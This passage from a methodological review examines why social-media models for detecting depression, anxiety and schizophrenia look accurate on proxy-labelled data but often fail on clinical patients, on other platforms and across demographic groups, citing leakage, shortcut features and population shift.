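Cohan and colleagues tried to remove this shortcut from their Reddit dataset of nine conditions. For both diagnosed users and controls, they deleted every post in a mental health forum and every other post that named a condition or used a general term such as "mental illness". They then trained five types of model on the remaining posts. The best F1 for depression was 0.54, from a model that found 45 percent of the diagnosed users. The best F1 for schizophrenia was 0.45.

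These scores are low for this field, partly because controls greatly outnumber diagnosed users. At the same sensitivity and specificity, a test set with equal groups would give an F1 of about 0.61 for depression. Cohan and colleagues didn't report how the models did with the deleted posts left in, so we don't know how much of the signal the deletion removed.

*Early Linguistic Pattern of Anxiety from Social Media Using Interpretable Linguistic Features* (Utsa, 2026) compares a model's performance before and after removing anxiety-related keywords and finds almost no difference. The dataset had 286,994 Reddit posts, half from anxiety forums and half from general ones such as AskReddit. Keywords such as "anxious", "panic" and drug names appeared in 71.9 percent of the anxiety posts and 0.7 percent of the others. Replacing them with a neutral token lowered the F1 score only from 0.893 to 0.887,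 and Utsa concludes that the model doesn't depend on keywords.

That is true of this model, but its inputs made the result almost certain. The model receives only 13 summary numbers per post, such as length, sentiment and the rate of first-person pronouns, so masking "panic" can change little except the sentiment scores. A neural network that processes the full text could use the word directly, and the experiment doesn't rule out that such models rely on it.

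It also leaves open what the model did detect. Pronoun counts alone gave an F1 of 0.870, which Utsa takes as support for the theory that anxious people focus on themselves. Cohan and colleagues measured the same habit in users with an anxiety diagnosis, after deleting mental health posts and matching the users with controls. The two groups differed by 0.28 standard deviations. If both groups follow a bell curve of equal width, this corresponds to an AUC of about 0.58, not far above chance. The most likely reason for the gap between the two results is that people in an anxiety forum are describing their own problems, while people on AskReddit are asking others questions. The model might well classify a post about any personal problem, such as a broken boiler, as anxious.

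### Controls who differ in other ways

Masking words cannot fix a badly chosen control group. One of the public datasets that Boulila, Varone and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage-Aware Calibrated Decision-Level Fusion for Mental-Health Text Classification*, drew on has 232,074 Reddit posts labelled "suicide" or "non-suicide". They come from two forums, SuicideWatch and one for teenagers. A model could do well on it by recognising homework and crushes. (Boulila and colleagues used only the posts about suicide.)

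Matching controls to diagnosed users reduces the problem. Cohan and colleagues chose controls who had posted in at least one of the same forums as the diagnosed user and had written between half and twice as many posts. Even so, the controls averaged 310 posts of about 26 words, while users with depression averaged 162 posts of about 45. Longer posts may be related to depression, or they may reflect the discussions that people who disclose a diagnosis prefer to join. Researchers can remove the difference in length by cutting everyone's text to the same length, as Cohan and colleagues suggest.

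### The same author or post on both sides of the split

Researchers who classify single posts often shuffle all the posts and set some aside for testing. If a woman with depression wrote 50 posts, about 40 might end up in the training data and 10 in the test data. A model can then classify those 10 correctly by recognising her spelling or mentions of her town or horse, without having learned any signs of depression. Splitting the data by user prevents this, because all of a person's posts go into either the training data or the test data. Studies that classify whole users usually do this automatically, but a third of the 75 studies that Chancellor and De Choudhury reviewed classified posts.

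Utsa compared the two methods, and splitting by post raised the F1 by only 0.7 percentage points. But the anxious users had written fewer than two posts each on average, so there was little for a model to recognise. The control posts also had no consistent author names. The effect could be much larger in a dataset with dozens of posts per person.

Copies of a post cause more damage. To enlarge small categories, researchers often add copies of existing posts with a few synonyms swapped or words deleted. Boulila and colleagues examined a merged set of 262,276 Reddit posts in which 43 percent were such copies. The schizophrenia category consisted of 500 original posts and 34,500 copies. After an ordinary random split, every schizophrenia post in the test set shared a source with a training post, as did 50.2 percent of the test set overall. Standard software for finding near-duplicates flagged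 only 29.1 percent of the test set, and 30 percent of the remaining posts still shared a source with a training post.

The team then split the data by original post and allowed no copies in the test set. Their final model had a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each category) of 0.844, so a model can still score fairly high after this correction, at least when the labels are just the forums people posted in. But Boulila and colleagues describe work by Hammad and Rababah in which the macro-F1 fell from about 0.96 to 0.67 once the researchers split by original post and added copies only to the training data.

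Some kinds of leakage are nearly harmless. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) compared several kinds on eight prediction tasks that used numerical tables instead of text. Duplicates shared between the training and test data consistently inflated scores, while putting all variables on a common scale before splitting the data made almost no difference. Readers therefore need to know which kind of leakage a study had to judge how much it might have affected the results.

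### Posts from after the diagnosis, and posts in pretraining

Someone diagnosed in March may write in April about sick leave, side effects or weight gain from a new drug. A model that learns from those posts may be detecting treatment rather than illness, which is no use for early detection because people who haven't seen a doctor aren't yet being treated. Cohan and colleagues' dataset includes each user's posts from 2006 to 2017, regardless of the date of diagnosis, and the researchers' deletions would miss a remark about weight gain.

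*Predicting Mental Health Help-Seeking Behaviour on Reddit* (Ahmed, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) largely avoided this problem. The study followed 6,337 users of general forums, 12.1 percent of whom later posted in a mental health forum. Its models used only what each user had written before first posting there, so the predictions did not depend on later posts. The researchers kept each user's posts together when splitting the data and also tested the models on a later four-year period. The best model reached a C-index of 0.823 in cross-validation and 0.856 on the later period. The C-index resembles AUC but also takes account of how soon the event happens.

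The event being predicted is posting in a mental health forum, which some users may do years after a diagnosis. Six measures of activity, such as how often people posted and in how many forums, also predicted it better (0.797) than their text did (0.763). People who post in many forums are more likely to post in a mental health forum at some point, whether or not they are ill. Activity is a legitimate predictor of such posts, but it would be a shortcut if someone used the same model to detect depression.

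Language models introduce another kind of leakage because they have processed huge amounts of text before researchers train or test them. MentalBERT and MentalRoBERTa, two of the models that Boulila and colleagues combined, learned from mental health posts on Reddit, and the test posts came from Reddit too. A general-purpose model may even have seen the post in which a user announced a diagnosis, although the researchers deleted it from the test data. No way of splitting the dataset can fix this, but researchers can test on posts written after the model's training data ends, or on text that was never public. It is hard to say how much this leakage raises scores in mental health, since developers seldom publish their training text.

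### A test set without ordinary sentences

A model can also score well because the test leaves out the hard part of the task. *Population-Level Profiling of DSM-5 Depressive Symptom Language Among Twitter Users* reports an unusually clear example, which the researchers found in their own work. They trained a classifier on 1,379 Reddit sentences, each marked by a psychologist as showing at least one of the nine DSM-5 symptoms of depression. Its macro-F1 on held-out sentences was 0.90, or 0.88 by a more conservative estimate.

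The researchers then ran the classifier on tweets, and it confidently assigned symptoms to unrelated ones, including sports banter. Of the tweets that their first system flagged, only 9 to 13 percent contained any language about depressive symptoms. The researchers had removed the 427 annotations marked as having no symptom and trained the classifier only on sentences with one. It had learned to tell fatigue from worthlessness, but not to recognise a sentence with no symptom. A separate filter was supposed to remove irrelevant tweets first, but it let nearly everything through. The held-out test couldn't reveal either problem, because it too contained only sentences with symptoms.

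The classifier had learned something about symptoms, since its top choice was right for 40 of the 50 tweets that did describe one. The researchers then added a language model as a second filter and raised the thresholds, which increased precision to between 48 and 59 percent while still finding 64 to 82 percent of the relevant tweets. At that precision, about half the tweets the system flags would be irrelevant. These figures are rough because they come from 150 tweets, and one person decided the final labels.

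### How common these faults are

Reviewers can count missing safeguards more easily than shortcuts, because finding a shortcut usually requires rerunning the study. In Chancellor and De Choudhury's review of 75 studies, 23 drew controls at random from the platform and 22 used people who hadn't disclosed a disorder. Only eight matched controls to the ill group on traits such as age, gender or activity. Two papers removed spam or advertisements, but apart from that and the matching, the reviewers saw no corrections for the biases they looked for. Only 32 papers reported all five basic facts about the model, such as the number of features and the method of validation.

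*Methodologies for Monitoring Mental Health on Twitter* (Di Cara, 2023) reviewed 164 studies, which used 119 adequately described datasets. For 80 of those datasets, researchers had found the ill group by searching for a keyword or phrase, and the papers did not make clear whether they removed those terms from the training text. If they left the terms in, a model may have learned to recognize the search terms instead of signs of illness. The studies also rarely explained how they divided their data, so readers often can't tell whether posts leaked between training and test sets. Sixty-eight of the 164 studies gave too little detail for anyone to attempt a replication.

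Di Cara's search ended in December 2021, so the count doesn't measure leakage through large language models. Leakage also occurs in other fields. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* cites a survey by Kapoor and Narayanan that found documented leakage in 294 papers across 17 fields.

### Whether a shortcut matters if it predicts

For some purposes, a prediction is useful whatever it is based on. Doctors used many signs of illness before anyone could explain them, and someone who mentions an antidepressant probably does have a history of depression or anxiety. A researcher who wants to find people with a known diagnosis on one forum this year can use the word "sertraline" without knowing why it works.

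The argument depends on the setting staying the same, and the usual test can't show what happens if it changes. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026), a study of fake news and sarcasm, points out that a random 80/20 split puts the shortcut in both the training and test data. A clinic that adopted an interviewer-only model would have to keep the same script and habits of follow-up questioning. Even then it would gain little, since the model would mostly repeat what the interviewer had just found out.

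The argument fails altogether for screening. Suppose 100 users of a forum have depression. Forty have written about their diagnosis there, and 60 have never seen a doctor or told anyone. A model that depends on mentions of a diagnosis would have a sensitivity of 100 percent in the usual test, where the ill group consists of people like the 40. Among all 100, it would find only the 40 who already know they are depressed and miss the 60 whom screening is meant to reach.

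Real models are less extreme, and Cohan and colleagues' results suggest that some signal remains in ordinary conversation. But everybody in their ill group had disclosed a diagnosis somewhere on Reddit, even if the researchers later removed the post from their data, so the data can't show whether people who keep quiet about depression write the same way. To find out, researchers have to recruit people without regard to what they post and assess them separately, as Kelley and colleagues did with questionnaires.

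Researchers can identify many bad datasets before recruiting any patients by training a model on information that should not help it detect illness, such as the interviewer's half of the conversation or the length of each post. If the model scores well, the dataset needs fixing before anyone draws conclusions from a better model.

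## Whether results carry over to patients and other groups

A researcher can correct all these faults and still have a model that works only on people like those in the dataset. The third premise is that the people in the study resemble the patients a clinician would use the model on. Any difference between the two groups is called a population shift. How much harm it does, and whether anyone can correct for it, depends on how the groups differ.

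### Three kinds of population shift

Suppose a team trains a model on the users of an online forum, half of whom have depression, and a family doctor wants to run it on messages from patients.

The patients may be older than the forum's users, or write shorter and more formal messages. Statisticians call this covariate shift, meaning that the distribution of text, P(text), changes while P(ill | text), the probability that the writer of a given message is ill, stays the same. The model can still make errors because its training data contained few such messages.

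The share of ill people will probably also be lower among patients than among the forum users, perhaps one in ten instead of half. If depressed patients write like depressed forum users, and healthy patients like healthy ones, the model's sensitivity, specificity and AUC stay the same, but a larger share of its alerts are false alarms. Anyone who knows the share of patients who are ill can correct the model's probabilities with a short calculation.

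The link between language and illness, P(ill | text), can also change. Someone who wrote that they felt "isolated" in 2019 was probably lonely, but someone who wrote the same thing in April 2020 may only have been obeying a lockdown. Researchers can't detect this change from the text alone, because the wording is the same. They need data from new people whose state of health is known.

Moving a model from social media to a clinic usually involves all of these changes at once, so when it fails there, it's hard to say why.

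### Three proxy models meet clinic patients

In *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media*, Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019) tested whether models trained on proxy labels for schizophrenia could recognise patients with the illness. They trained three such models on Twitter users, each with a different ill group. The first group was 861 followers of a support organisation, the Schizophrenia and Related Disorders Alliance of America, chosen because an earlier study had treated following a similar account as a sign of the illness. The second was 412 people who had said they were diagnosed with schizophrenia. For the third, two psychiatrists read 635 such statements, each with the ten posts before and after it, and the team kept the 153 users whose statements looked genuine. The controls were random Twitter users who never mentioned schizophrenia and resembled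 the ill group in how much they posted and how many followers they had.

The team also recruited 88 patients between 15 and 35 years old from psychiatric departments. Their diagnoses came from a clinical examination that included the SCID structured interview. The healthy controls were 55 people whom researchers had screened for psychiatric disorders. Everyone provided a complete Facebook or Twitter archive. The team trained a fourth model on most of this data and kept the data from 20 patients and 9 controls for testing. All four models used the frequencies of 500 words and short phrases and of about 50 word categories.

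| Ill group in training | AUC in cross-validation | AUC on clinic test set | Patients flagged (of 20) | Healthy controls flagged (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followers of a support account | 0.95 | 0.20 | 2 | 5 |
| Self-reported diagnosis | 0.80 | 0.38 | 12 | 7 |
| Self-report checked by psychiatrists | 0.85 | 0.51 | 15 | 8 |
| Clinic patients | 0.76 | 0.82 | 14 | 1 |

The model that scored best in cross-validation did worst on patients. Its AUC was 0.20, well below the 0.5 expected by chance. In about 144 of the 180 possible pairs of one patient and one healthy control, it gave the healthy person the higher score. The best proxy model flagged nearly everyone as ill. It classified 16 of the 29 people correctly, while labeling everyone ill would have been correct for 20.

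The words behind the predictions explain part of this. In the model trained on followers, "mental health", "help" and "illness" counted most strongly towards schizophrenia, along with "stigma" and "care". Charities, carers and campaigners also use these words and follow support organisations. Swearing counted against schizophrenia, and the model classified one patient who swore a great deal as healthy. It classified a healthy control who had joked about being "mentally ill" as having schizophrenia. The word "I'm" counted towards health in the followers model but towards illness in the patient model.

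The psychiatrists' checks removed many of the bystanders, but the resulting model still depended on people describing their struggles in public. It missed another patient who had posted mostly about travel and hobbies.

### What 29 people can establish

The scores are imprecise because the test set has so few people. By a standard formula, a model guessing at random would have an AUC between about 0.27 and 0.73 in 95 out of 100 test sets of this size. The scores of 0.38 and 0.51 are therefore both compatible with guessing, and the difference between them could easily be luck. The score of 0.20 is below that range and is probably a real reversal. The patient model's 0.82 is probably better than chance, but its true value could plausibly be anywhere between 0.67 and 0.97.

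The comparison also favours the patient model. Its test users came from the same recruitment as its training users, so 0.82 is an internal validation result, while the other models were tested on people from a new source. Its performance at another hospital is unknown. It may also have been able to use platform as a shortcut, because 73 of the 88 patients provided Facebook data but only 32 of the 55 controls did. A classifier using only the platform each person's posts came from would have an AUC of about 0.62 on the full group.

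A more serious problem is that the proxy models were trained on Twitter posts, while 99 percent of the posts in the clinic dataset came from Facebook. The people and the quality of the labels also differed, so the models' failure can't be attributed to the change of platform alone. Another difference is that most of the patients' accounts were private, and people may write differently for friends than for the public.

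Ernala and colleagues anticipated the objection about platforms. They represented the words from each platform as vectors, lists of numbers that place words with similar meanings close together. The similarity between Facebook and Twitter language was 0.98 for the patients and 0.84 for the controls, where 1 is identical. But when they later used the same type of measure to compare the proxy datasets with the patient data, the self-report dataset also scored 0.98, and the model trained on it failed. So a similarity of 0.98 on this kind of measure doesn't guarantee that a model will carry over.

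The study shows that a model can score high in cross-validation on proxy labels and still fail completely on patients. We can't tell from it how much of that failure a researcher could have avoided by testing the model on patients' Twitter posts.

### How much damage a change of platform does

A later study by some of the same researchers comes close to answering that, because it used clinical diagnoses throughout and changed only the platform. Nguyen (2022), *Cross-Platform Detection of Psychiatric Hospitalization via Social Media Data*, used Facebook, Twitter or Instagram data shared by 141 patients with schizophrenia or a related disorder and 127 healthy controls. The team took each patient's posts from the six months before a psychiatric hospital stay and each control's posts from a random six months. They then trained a model on each platform and tested each model on all three.

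| Trained on | Tested on Facebook (AUC) | Tested on Twitter (AUC) | Tested on Instagram (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 0.73 | 0.77 if trained there; 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Twitter | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| Instagram | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.85 |

The Facebook model scored 0.57 on Twitter, compared with 0.77 for a model trained on Twitter. Every model performed close to chance outside the platform it was trained on, even though the diagnoses were clinical and many of the same people appeared in both datasets. A change of platform alone could therefore have caused much of the failure that Ernala and colleagues observed.

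The patients' behaviour differed between platforms in ways that would cause errors in almost any model. The median patient posted more than the median control on Facebook over six months (260 posts against 184), but far less on Twitter (37 against 138). On average, platforms shared fewer than five of their 25 most important features. Nguyen attributes this to people showing a different part of their identity on each platform. Some of the difference may simply arise because Instagram captions and Facebook comments are different kinds of text, whoever writes them.

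The Twitter figures are uncertain because only seven patients had usable Twitter data. The scores within a platform may also be too high. Patients were 63 percent male and 45 percent Black, compared with 30 and 15 percent of controls, so a model could score better by detecting sex or race. The study also compared patients about to enter hospital with healthy people, not with patients who stayed well, so its models may have detected the disorder rather than the approaching crisis. None of these problems gives reason to think the models transfer better than the results showed.

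Depression models have the same difficulty. In *Do Models of Mental Health Based on Social Media Data Generalize?*, Harrigian, Aguirre and Dredze (2020) trained classifiers on several platforms and found that performance dropped substantially when they applied a classifier to a different platform. They also found confounding factors that can lead researchers to overestimate performance. *Improving the Generalizability of Depression Detection by Leveraging Clinical Questionnaires* reports that the factors they investigated included differences in time period, sample size and people's willingness to disclose a diagnosis. It adds that a model can fail to generalize even between two Reddit datasets if their creators selected users by different rules.

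Newer language models haven't removed the problem. Pall and Yadav (2026), in *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing*, trained four of the smaller kind on 35,556 posts with the labels normal, depression, anxiety and stress. On held-out posts from the same collection, the AUC was at least 0.98. For the three models with a fair test on Reddit, it fell to between 0.64 and 0.69 there, and on Twitter it was about 0.60 for all four. (The fourth had already learned from the Reddit collection used for testing.)

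These drops overstate the effect of the platform, because the labels changed as well. The Reddit and Twitter test sets recorded emotions, and the researchers converted sadness to depression, fear to anxiety and anger to stress. An angry comment about a referee would count as stress. A model that correctly recognised depression could therefore have scored badly on these test sets. The Reddit comments were also shorter, averaging 14 words compared with 118 in the original collection.

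Some evidence does suggest that what a model learns on one platform can help on another. *StressRoBERTa* (2025) reports an F1 of 82 percent for detecting stress in tweets with a model further trained on Reddit text about depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder. This is weaker evidence that a finished model can be used on another platform without further training, because researchers who use this technique normally then train the model on labelled examples of the new task.

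### Markers that hold for one group and not another

The link between language and illness can differ among users of the same platform. In *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024) studied 868 American Facebook users who had completed the PHQ-9. Half were Black and half White, and the team matched the two groups by age and gender.

Among all participants, those with higher depression scores used "I", "me" and "my" more, as many earlier studies had found. Within each group, however, the link held only for White participants. Black participants used these words more overall, but those with higher depression scores did not use them more than other Black participants. A model that relied on these words would therefore tend to overestimate depression in Black users and fail to identify which of them were depressed. Five groups of negative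 words, including words about worthlessness and being an outsider, followed the same pattern.

The team then trained models on each group separately, with similar amounts of text, and measured how strongly the predictions correlated with PHQ-9 scores. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| | Tested on White users | Tested on Black users |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on White users | 0.39 | 0.13 |
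| Trained on Black users | 0.20 | 0.13 |

A shortage of Black users in the training data can't fully explain the model's poor performance on them, although this is the usual explanation when a model does poorly on a minority. The model trained only on Black users did no better on them than the one trained only on White users, and it even did somewhat better on White users than on Black users. Models based on BERT, a neural language model, showed the same pattern.

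Rai and colleagues suggest that depression may not show in the language of Black users, or may show in features the study didn't measure, such as tone of voice or other categories of words. The PHQ-9 may also work differently in the two groups. The study's results aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, and they cover only two groups on one platform. Even for White users, a correlation of 0.39 accounts for just 15 percent of the variation in scores, which is too little to judge an individual, and the figure for Black users is under 2 percent.

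Results on Twitter data are less consistent. In *Gender and Racial Fairness in Depression Research using Social Media*, Aguirre, Harrigian and Dredze (2021) trained depression classifiers on the CLPsych users and on a larger dataset with 1,400 depressed users and 1,400 controls. On CLPsych, the F1 was 0.77 for White women and 0.41 for women of colour. In the larger dataset, women of colour had the highest F1 of any group (0.91) and men of colour had the lowest (0.45).

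This reversal suggests that small samples contributed heavily to the gaps. The CLPsych training data contained no Hispanic men. The researchers also had to use another model to infer race and gender from people's tweets, and in its own tests that model was right about race about 82 percent of the time. The exact sizes of the gaps are therefore unreliable, although in each dataset one group of people of colour fared much worse than everyone else.

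The researchers tried to close the gap in the larger dataset by changing the mix of people in the training data.

| Group | F1, data as collected | F1, mix matched to a US survey | F1, equal groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| White women | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Women of colour | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| White men | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Men of colour | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.48 |

With equal groups, the difference between men of colour and White men shrank from 0.38 to 0.20, but almost all of that came from worse results for White men. The mix based on survey estimates helped men of colour more, though they still had the lowest score. A fairness measure based only on the gap would not show that equal groups made the model worse for nearly everyone. When Aguirre and colleagues gradually added training data in the CLPsych experiment, results for under-represented groups kept improving, even once all the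 new examples came from other groups. Collecting more data is therefore worth trying, but Rai and colleagues' results show that it may not be enough.

### How a model goes out of date

Language changes over time, even among the same users on the same platform. The CLPsych tweets date from 2008 to 2013, and researchers still train and compare models on them.

*The Problem of Semantic Shift in Longitudinal Monitoring of Social Media* (2022) examined how changes in word meaning affected estimates of mental health during the COVID-19 pandemic. Words such as "panic" and "isolated", which might point to illness in an ordinary year, could also come up in posts about shortages and lockdowns. The study found that a few words with unstable meanings can substantially change a model's estimate of the trend.

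Errors that cancel out do little harm to a health ministry's population statistics. But if a word changes its meaning for millions of people in the same month, the errors all go in one direction. The ministry can't detect such a change from a model's scores on older data, so it would need a survey from the same months.

If a model scores about as well on newer posts as on older ones, that is only mildly reassuring when the labels come from old disclosures. In Harrigian and Dredze's follow-up of the CLPsych users, the models' scores barely fell, even though many of the labels were probably out of date.

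Slower changes in language can matter too. *A Multidimensional Framework for Evaluating Lexical Semantic Change with Social Science Applications* (2024) found that the terms "mental health" and "mental illness" had changed in two large text collections, in ways that suggest people now apply them more widely and treat more experiences as disorders. "Mental health" was the strongest sign of schizophrenia in the followers model that Ernala and colleagues tested, and it becomes a weaker sign as people use the term more casually.

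Platforms also gain and lose members. If teenagers leave a platform and their parents stay, the average post changes even if nobody writes differently. A model's estimate of depression among users might fall only because depressed users have left. Schizophrenia usually begins in adolescence or early adulthood, so if young people move from text to images and video, models of schizophrenia could lose much of the text they need.

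Writing posts with AI could change the link between language and illness more directly. Someone who asks a chatbot to tidy up a post may lose the misspellings, repetitions and frequent use of "I" that a model counts. The chatbot may also add polite phrases about wellbeing that the writer would not have used. If depressed people rely on such help more than others, a model could even learn to use AI-written style as a new shortcut for detecting depression. Few published studies seem to have measured any of this, so the size of the effect is hard to judge. Researchers could start by asking people with known PHQ-9 scores to write posts with and without a chatbot, then comparing a model's output on the two versions.

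### Models that may use only symptoms

One remedy is to let a model use only signs of the illness, as in *Improving the Generalizability of Depression Detection by Leveraging Clinical Questionnaires*. The team first trained nine detectors, one for each symptom in the PHQ-9, on posts that matched handwritten patterns such as "can't sleep". It removed posts in which the symptoms were hypothetical, denied or somebody else's. A second model then used only each post's nine symptom scores to decide whether the user was depressed, so mentions of homework or a favourite game couldn't easily affect the decision.

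The team compared this model with an unrestricted one based on BERT, using three Reddit datasets. One was the dataset of depression-forum members and AskReddit users described earlier. The table shows the results for models trained on that dataset and tested on either new users from it or users from Yates and colleagues' collection of self-reported diagnoses.

| Model | AUC on forum-member data | AUC on self-report data |
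|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted BERT | 0.98 | 0.66 |
| Nine symptom scores | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| Nine symptom scores plus one free score | 0.95 | 0.59 |

The most informative part of the experiment was the free score, an extra number per post that the team added to the symptom model and that could stand for anything that helped it classify the training users. With it, the model performed better on the dataset it was trained on but worse than plain BERT on the other dataset, because even a single unrestricted number let it use shortcuts again.

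The symptom-based models had a smaller advantage in other transfers. When the models were trained on self-reported diagnoses and tested on eRisk users, BERT had the higher AUC, 0.84 against 0.80. But across the six transfers, the symptom-based models usually matched or beat BERT. They also let a clinician see which posts and symptoms led to a prediction. Some symptom detectors were weak, with an F1 of only 0.54 for loss of interest, and could misclassify "I completely lost my interest in him" as a symptom.

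All three datasets came from Reddit and used proxy labels, so the experiment shows that a symptom model generalizes better across different ways of selecting users. It did not test the model on patients, and according to the paper, such models are likely to fail on other sources, such as clinical notes. Li and colleagues' more recent model also uses PHQ-9 symptoms, but still performed clearly worse when moved from Chinese to English data.

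Symptom models may not help with differences between groups either. The PHQ-9 includes feelings of worthlessness, but in Rai and colleagues' data, words about worthlessness tracked depression only in White users. The same would be true of a model that detected those words perfectly.

### Retraining on local patients

A clinic could instead retrain the model on data from its own patients. In Ernala and colleagues' study, a model trained on 68 patients and 46 controls outperformed others trained on up to 1,400 Twitter users, although it had the advantages described above. The team concludes that researchers who want to inform clinical decisions have to use patient data. The team suggests that proxies could still help these researchers find people to invite into clinical studies, and that patients could donate their social media archives.

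Pall and Yadav measured how much a small amount of local data improves their models. They trained the models a little further on a tenth of each new dataset (625 Reddit comments and 286 tweets), and the average AUC on the remaining nine tenths rose by 0.216. Some of this gain must come from learning the new labels, for example that anger now counted as stress, so a clinic that kept the same definition of depression might gain less.

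They also used the same examples only to correct the models' probabilities. A model is well calibrated if, among people to whom it gives a 70 percent chance of illness, about 70 percent are ill. On the tweets, the models' confidence was off by about 50 percentage points on average. Dividing the models' raw scores by a single number chosen for each platform removed 88 percent of the calibration error, but left the AUC practically unchanged. A clinic that only recalibrated a model would therefore get more accurate probabilities, but the model still couldn't distinguish people who are ill from people who aren't.

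Training on local data doesn't always help, as with the model trained on Black Facebook users. A clinic therefore needs to test the model on a large enough second group of patients, kept out of the training data. With 100 patients and 100 controls, an AUC of 0.80 has a margin of error of about ±0.06, compared with about ±0.15 for the patient model in the test on 29 people. To check each group separately, the clinic would need about 100 patients and 100 controls from each. It would also have to repeat the test when patients move to a new platform or the language changes. All this testing would make the tool rather expensive, even if it looked almost free at first.

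### People who leave nothing to analyse

None of these remedies helps with people who don't post. Of the 141 patients in Nguyen's study, only seven had usable Twitter data from the six months before a hospital stay, so even a perfect Twitter-based tool would have had nothing to analyse for the other 134. All 141 had a usable account on at least one of the three platforms and had agreed to share it, so the proportion with usable Twitter data is presumably even lower among patients in general.

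Others post but never mention their health, like the patient who wrote about travel and hobbies. If their illness affects their language in subtler ways, a model trained on patients might detect it, but a model trained on people who disclose their illness is unlikely to learn those signs. Clinicians can use private accounts only with the patient's consent, and patients who refuse may differ from those who agree, perhaps because they are more suspicious, more ashamed or more unwell. Aguirre and colleagues point out that attitudes to discussing mental health vary between cultures, so people who don't discuss their illness are unlikely to be a random sample of everyone who is ill.

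A model's test score leaves out people who post too little for the model to analyse. Suppose 100 people in a town have depression, 60 of them post enough, and the model's sensitivity is 80 percent. The model would find 48 of the 100, but the published sensitivity would still be 80 percent because the study could only include people with enough posts. Even a perfect model would find only 60, and the town would need questionnaires or appointments to find the other 40.

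## What studies with clinical labels have found

A few research teams have linked what people write or say to a diagnosis from a medical record or a structured interview, instead of using labels based on online behaviour. Most of the AUCs they report for social media text are between 0.65 and 0.80, well below the scores common on forum data. These results are still the best evidence that language contains information a clinic could use.

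### Text from before the first diagnosis

For *Facebook language predicts depression in medical records*, Eichstaedt, Smith and colleagues (2018) asked patients in a large urban emergency department to share their Facebook posts and medical records. The study included 114 patients whose records contained a code for depression and who had written at least 500 words on Facebook before the code first appeared. For each of them, the team chose five patients without such a code and used only their posts from before the same date. About one in six people in the study therefore had depression, which the team considered closer to real life than the even split in many earlier studies.

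The model used words, two-word phrases and topics. In cross-validation on all 683 patients, it reached an AUC of 0.69. Demographic characteristics alone gave 0.57, the length and frequency of posts gave 0.59, and the time of posting gave 0.54. Adding these to the text did not improve the result. In Kelley and colleagues' study, by contrast, a year of tweets added very little to age and gender.

The team also tested how early the signal appeared, using 307 patients who had posted in every period. Posts from the six months before diagnosis gave an AUC of 0.72, while posts from three to nine months before gave 0.62. Only 56 of these patients had depression, so each figure has a margin of error of roughly ±0.08. But if the posts reflected a developing illness, we would expect the signal to grow like this as diagnosis approached.

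The labels are better than a self-reported diagnosis, but they do not come from an examination done for the study. A depression code can simply mean that a patient mentioned a past episode, and some controls must have had depression that no doctor noticed. Such errors probably lower the AUC. But the team also excluded 76 people from the control group because they had a related diagnosis or an antidepressant prescription. A real emergency department would have to include these borderline cases, which are probably the hardest to classify.

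One of the strongest signs of a later depression diagnosis was a topic containing the words "hospital", "pain" and "surgery". People who often see doctors have more chances to receive a depression code, so the model may partly detect contact with medical care. *Evaluating the predictability of medical conditions from social media posts*, a study of 999 patients, gives another reason to suspect this. Facebook language improved on demographic predictions for 18 of 21 groups of diseases, and it worked particularly well for diabetes as well as for depression, anxiety and psychoses.

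Schizophrenia and related disorders usually begin with psychosis, a loss of contact with reality that can involve hallucinations or delusions. In *Identifying signals associated with psychiatric illness utilizing language and images*, Birnbaum, Norel and colleagues (2020) looked for earlier signs in private Facebook messages and photos. They recruited 79 people with schizophrenia spectrum disorders, 74 with mood disorders (mostly major depression) and 70 healthy volunteers. The diagnoses came from medical records, and the team had screened the volunteers with a structured diagnostic interview (the SCID) or a questionnaire. The model used data from the 18 months before each patient's first psychiatric hospital stay.

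| Comparison | AUC in cross-validation | AUC from knowing only each person's sex |
|---|---|---|
| Mood disorder or healthy | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Schizophrenia spectrum or healthy | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Schizophrenia spectrum or mood disorder | 0.72 | 0.70 |

The last column follows from the make-up of the groups. Men made up 67 percent of the schizophrenia group but 27 percent of the mood disorder group and 29 percent of the volunteers. A model could have produced much of the schizophrenia result by telling men's messages from women's. The team found no link between sex and language within the schizophrenia group or among the volunteers, which counts against this explanation. But only 20 of the volunteers were men, and a model can combine many differences that are each too small to detect. The result for mood disorders is more convincing because that group and the volunteers had almost the same share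 of men.

The model also didn't separate the groups better as the hospital stay approached. The researchers trained it on messages from the last three months and tested it on other people's messages from each three-month period. The AUC for distinguishing patients with schizophrenia spectrum disorders from volunteers was 0.69 in both the earliest and last periods. The researchers suggest that some markers of illness may be present more than a year before the hospital stay. A lasting difference between the groups, such as sex, background or phone, would also keep the AUC steady. Both patient groups posted smaller photos than the volunteers, and the researchers could not rule out that the groups used different cameras.

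The comparison between the two illnesses is valuable because it resembles a diagnostic aid's task. When the model chose among all three groups, it classified 52 to 57 percent of people correctly, compared with 29 to 37 percent by chance. Some of its errors were reasonable. It repeatedly classified eight people with schizophrenia spectrum disorders as having mood disorders, and the records of seven of them described significant mood symptoms.

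### Signs of a relapse

Up to 80 percent of patients relapse within five years of a first psychotic episode. A few weeks' warning could give their clinicians time to act. In *Detecting relapse in youth with psychotic disorders*, Birnbaum, Ernala and colleagues (2019) studied 52,815 Facebook posts by 51 patients who had each returned to hospital at least once. They counted the month before a readmission as a relapse month and every other month as healthy. In relapse months, the patients on average used more words about anger and death, swore more, and wrote less about work and friends.

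To predict relapses, the team trained a model to flag unusual months, using 90 percent of the healthy months as training data. They then tested it on the remaining 72 healthy months and all 49 relapse months. The model caught 71 percent of the relapse months. The abstract reports this as a specificity of 0.71, a term that usually refers to the share of healthy cases correctly left unflagged. The team treated healthy months as the positive class, which reverses the usual meanings of sensitivity and specificity.

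| | Relapse months | Healthy months |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 35 | 45 |
| Not flagged | 14 | 27 |
| Total | 49 | 72 |

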